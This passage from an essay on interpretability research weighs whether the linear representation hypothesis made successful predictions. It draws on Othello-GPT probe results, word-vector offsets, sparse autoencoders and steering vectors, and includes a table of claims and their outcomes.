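Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, in which one neuron's activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

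Defenders can reply that the new labels also made successful edits possible, but this is incomplete because the gradient-based edits had worked almost as well with the old labels. The new labels added a fixed vector for each change, so the vector for "mine" works on both players' turns. No single vector for "black" works throughout the game, because turning a white disc black requires adding the "mine" direction on black's turns and the "yours" direction on white's turns.

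The change of labels was also less arbitrary than the objection suggests. The same relabelling rule made the probes work for every square, and it did not refer to the activations. The rule follows from the game's symmetry, since swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. Someone could have worked out from the rules of the game that "mine" and "yours" are the more useful labels, although Nanda says he saw this only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that did not depend on the probes, in attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

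Together, these results are good evidence that the relabelling identified a feature the network uses, rather than merely saving the hypothesis. They are much weaker evidence about how often a search for new labels would succeed elsewhere. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine every legal move, so an accurate representation of the board is extremely useful to the network. Nanda estimates that this representation takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions, and he warns that language has no comparably simple and complete description.

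Even in Othello-GPT, the board doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes arrived at all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

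They also found an unexpected linear representation. A linear probe could identify which discs had just changed colour, and subtracting its direction reduced the number of errors on the edited board from 1.69 to 0.49. This is another example that supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction about that feature.

### Other claims and their outcomes

Few of the other claims about linear representations came with a test and a criterion for passing it. Each claim in the table is judged as worded, so a claim about every relation or feature fails if there are clear exceptions, even if a weaker version is true.

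| Claim | Who made it, and when | Test | Outcome | Stated in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear representation underlies the Othello board | Olah, by early 2023, according to Nanda | Linear probes and edits | Confirmed | Yes, but known only second-hand |
| Othello-GPT tracks the player to move instead of black and white | Nanda, 2023 | Separate probes for each player's turns, then edits | Confirmed | Yes, in his notes before he trained the probes |
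| Every relation between words has a constant offset | A generalisation from the 2013 result of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig | Analogies and measured offsets for 40 relations | Failed, though inflections share a rough direction | No |
| Removing one direction removes a concept | An assumption behind the gender projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | Clustering and classifiers on the altered vectors | Failed | As an assumption, not a prediction |
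| Linear relations are those whose words often occur together | Merullo and colleagues, 2025 | Counts from the training text, compared with linear maps | Partly confirmed, as a correlation | No, it explained a known difference |
| Dictionaries recover a model's features | An implication of the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, in Smith's view | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 | Partly confirmed | Yes, but without a pass mark |
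| Adding a concept's direction reliably changes behaviour | A general expectation behind steering, from about 2023 | Effects on individual questions in dozens of datasets | Partly confirmed, with many reversals | As an expectation, without a success rate |
| Each feature has one dimension | Elhage and colleagues, 2022, in their definition | A search for circular features, and edits to them | Failed for days and months | Yes, as part of the definition |

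The claim about offsets is the least like a prediction. Nanda and colleagues credit Mikolov, Yih and Zweig with introducing the linear representation hypothesis, but in 2013 the three researchers were reporting a regularity that surprised them. Their point did not require every relation to have a constant offset, so the failure to find one for every relation counts against how others generalised their result, not against the result.

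Whether the prediction about gender held depends on what "removes" means. Removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting a two-valued label, but the 2016 projection left much of the gender information in place.

Merullo and colleagues set out to explain why linear maps worked for capitals but not for chief executives, so that contrast cannot also test their explanation. A stricter test would be to predict which relations in a new model should have linear maps, and only then run probes.

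Dictionaries are the strongest case of a broad expectation that led to new results. Smith credits *Toy Models of Superposition* with giving theoretical reasons to expect that something like a sparse autoencoder would find interesting features, and researchers then found many. But he points out that stronger versions of the hypothesis imply one true set of features, which large enough dictionaries should approach. In 2024, he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since found many features that persist as dictionaries grow, but their theory doesn't specify how many should.

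Nobody had said in advance on how many questions a steering vector could move the model's answer in the wrong direction before the claim would fail. In the comments on Smith's post, one of Tan's collaborators took the poor results for many concepts as a sign that those concepts are not linear, but considered this only weak evidence against the strong form and "definitely not a rigorous conclusion".

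The claim that each feature has one dimension could be proved wrong, because the 2022 definition gave each feature a single direction and a single amount. The wider definition that now includes circles came after the counterexample, so it doesn't get credit for predicting them.

Smith, a sceptic, argued in 2024 that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis was probably false. In a later review, he wrote that he should have been more confident and that his post had anticipated a move away from that view. But the move he describes is mostly a change in researchers' opinions, which does not test the hypothesis. He also discussed circular features below the post, but they were already public, so they do not count as a result he predicted.

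The confirmed predictions should be discounted in a similar way. We know about Olah's because Nanda mentioned it in a post announcing that it had come true, and about Nanda's because he published his notes with a successful result. Researchers have less reason to publish a private guess that wasn't confirmed, so we can't infer from two successes with Othello how often such guesses are right.
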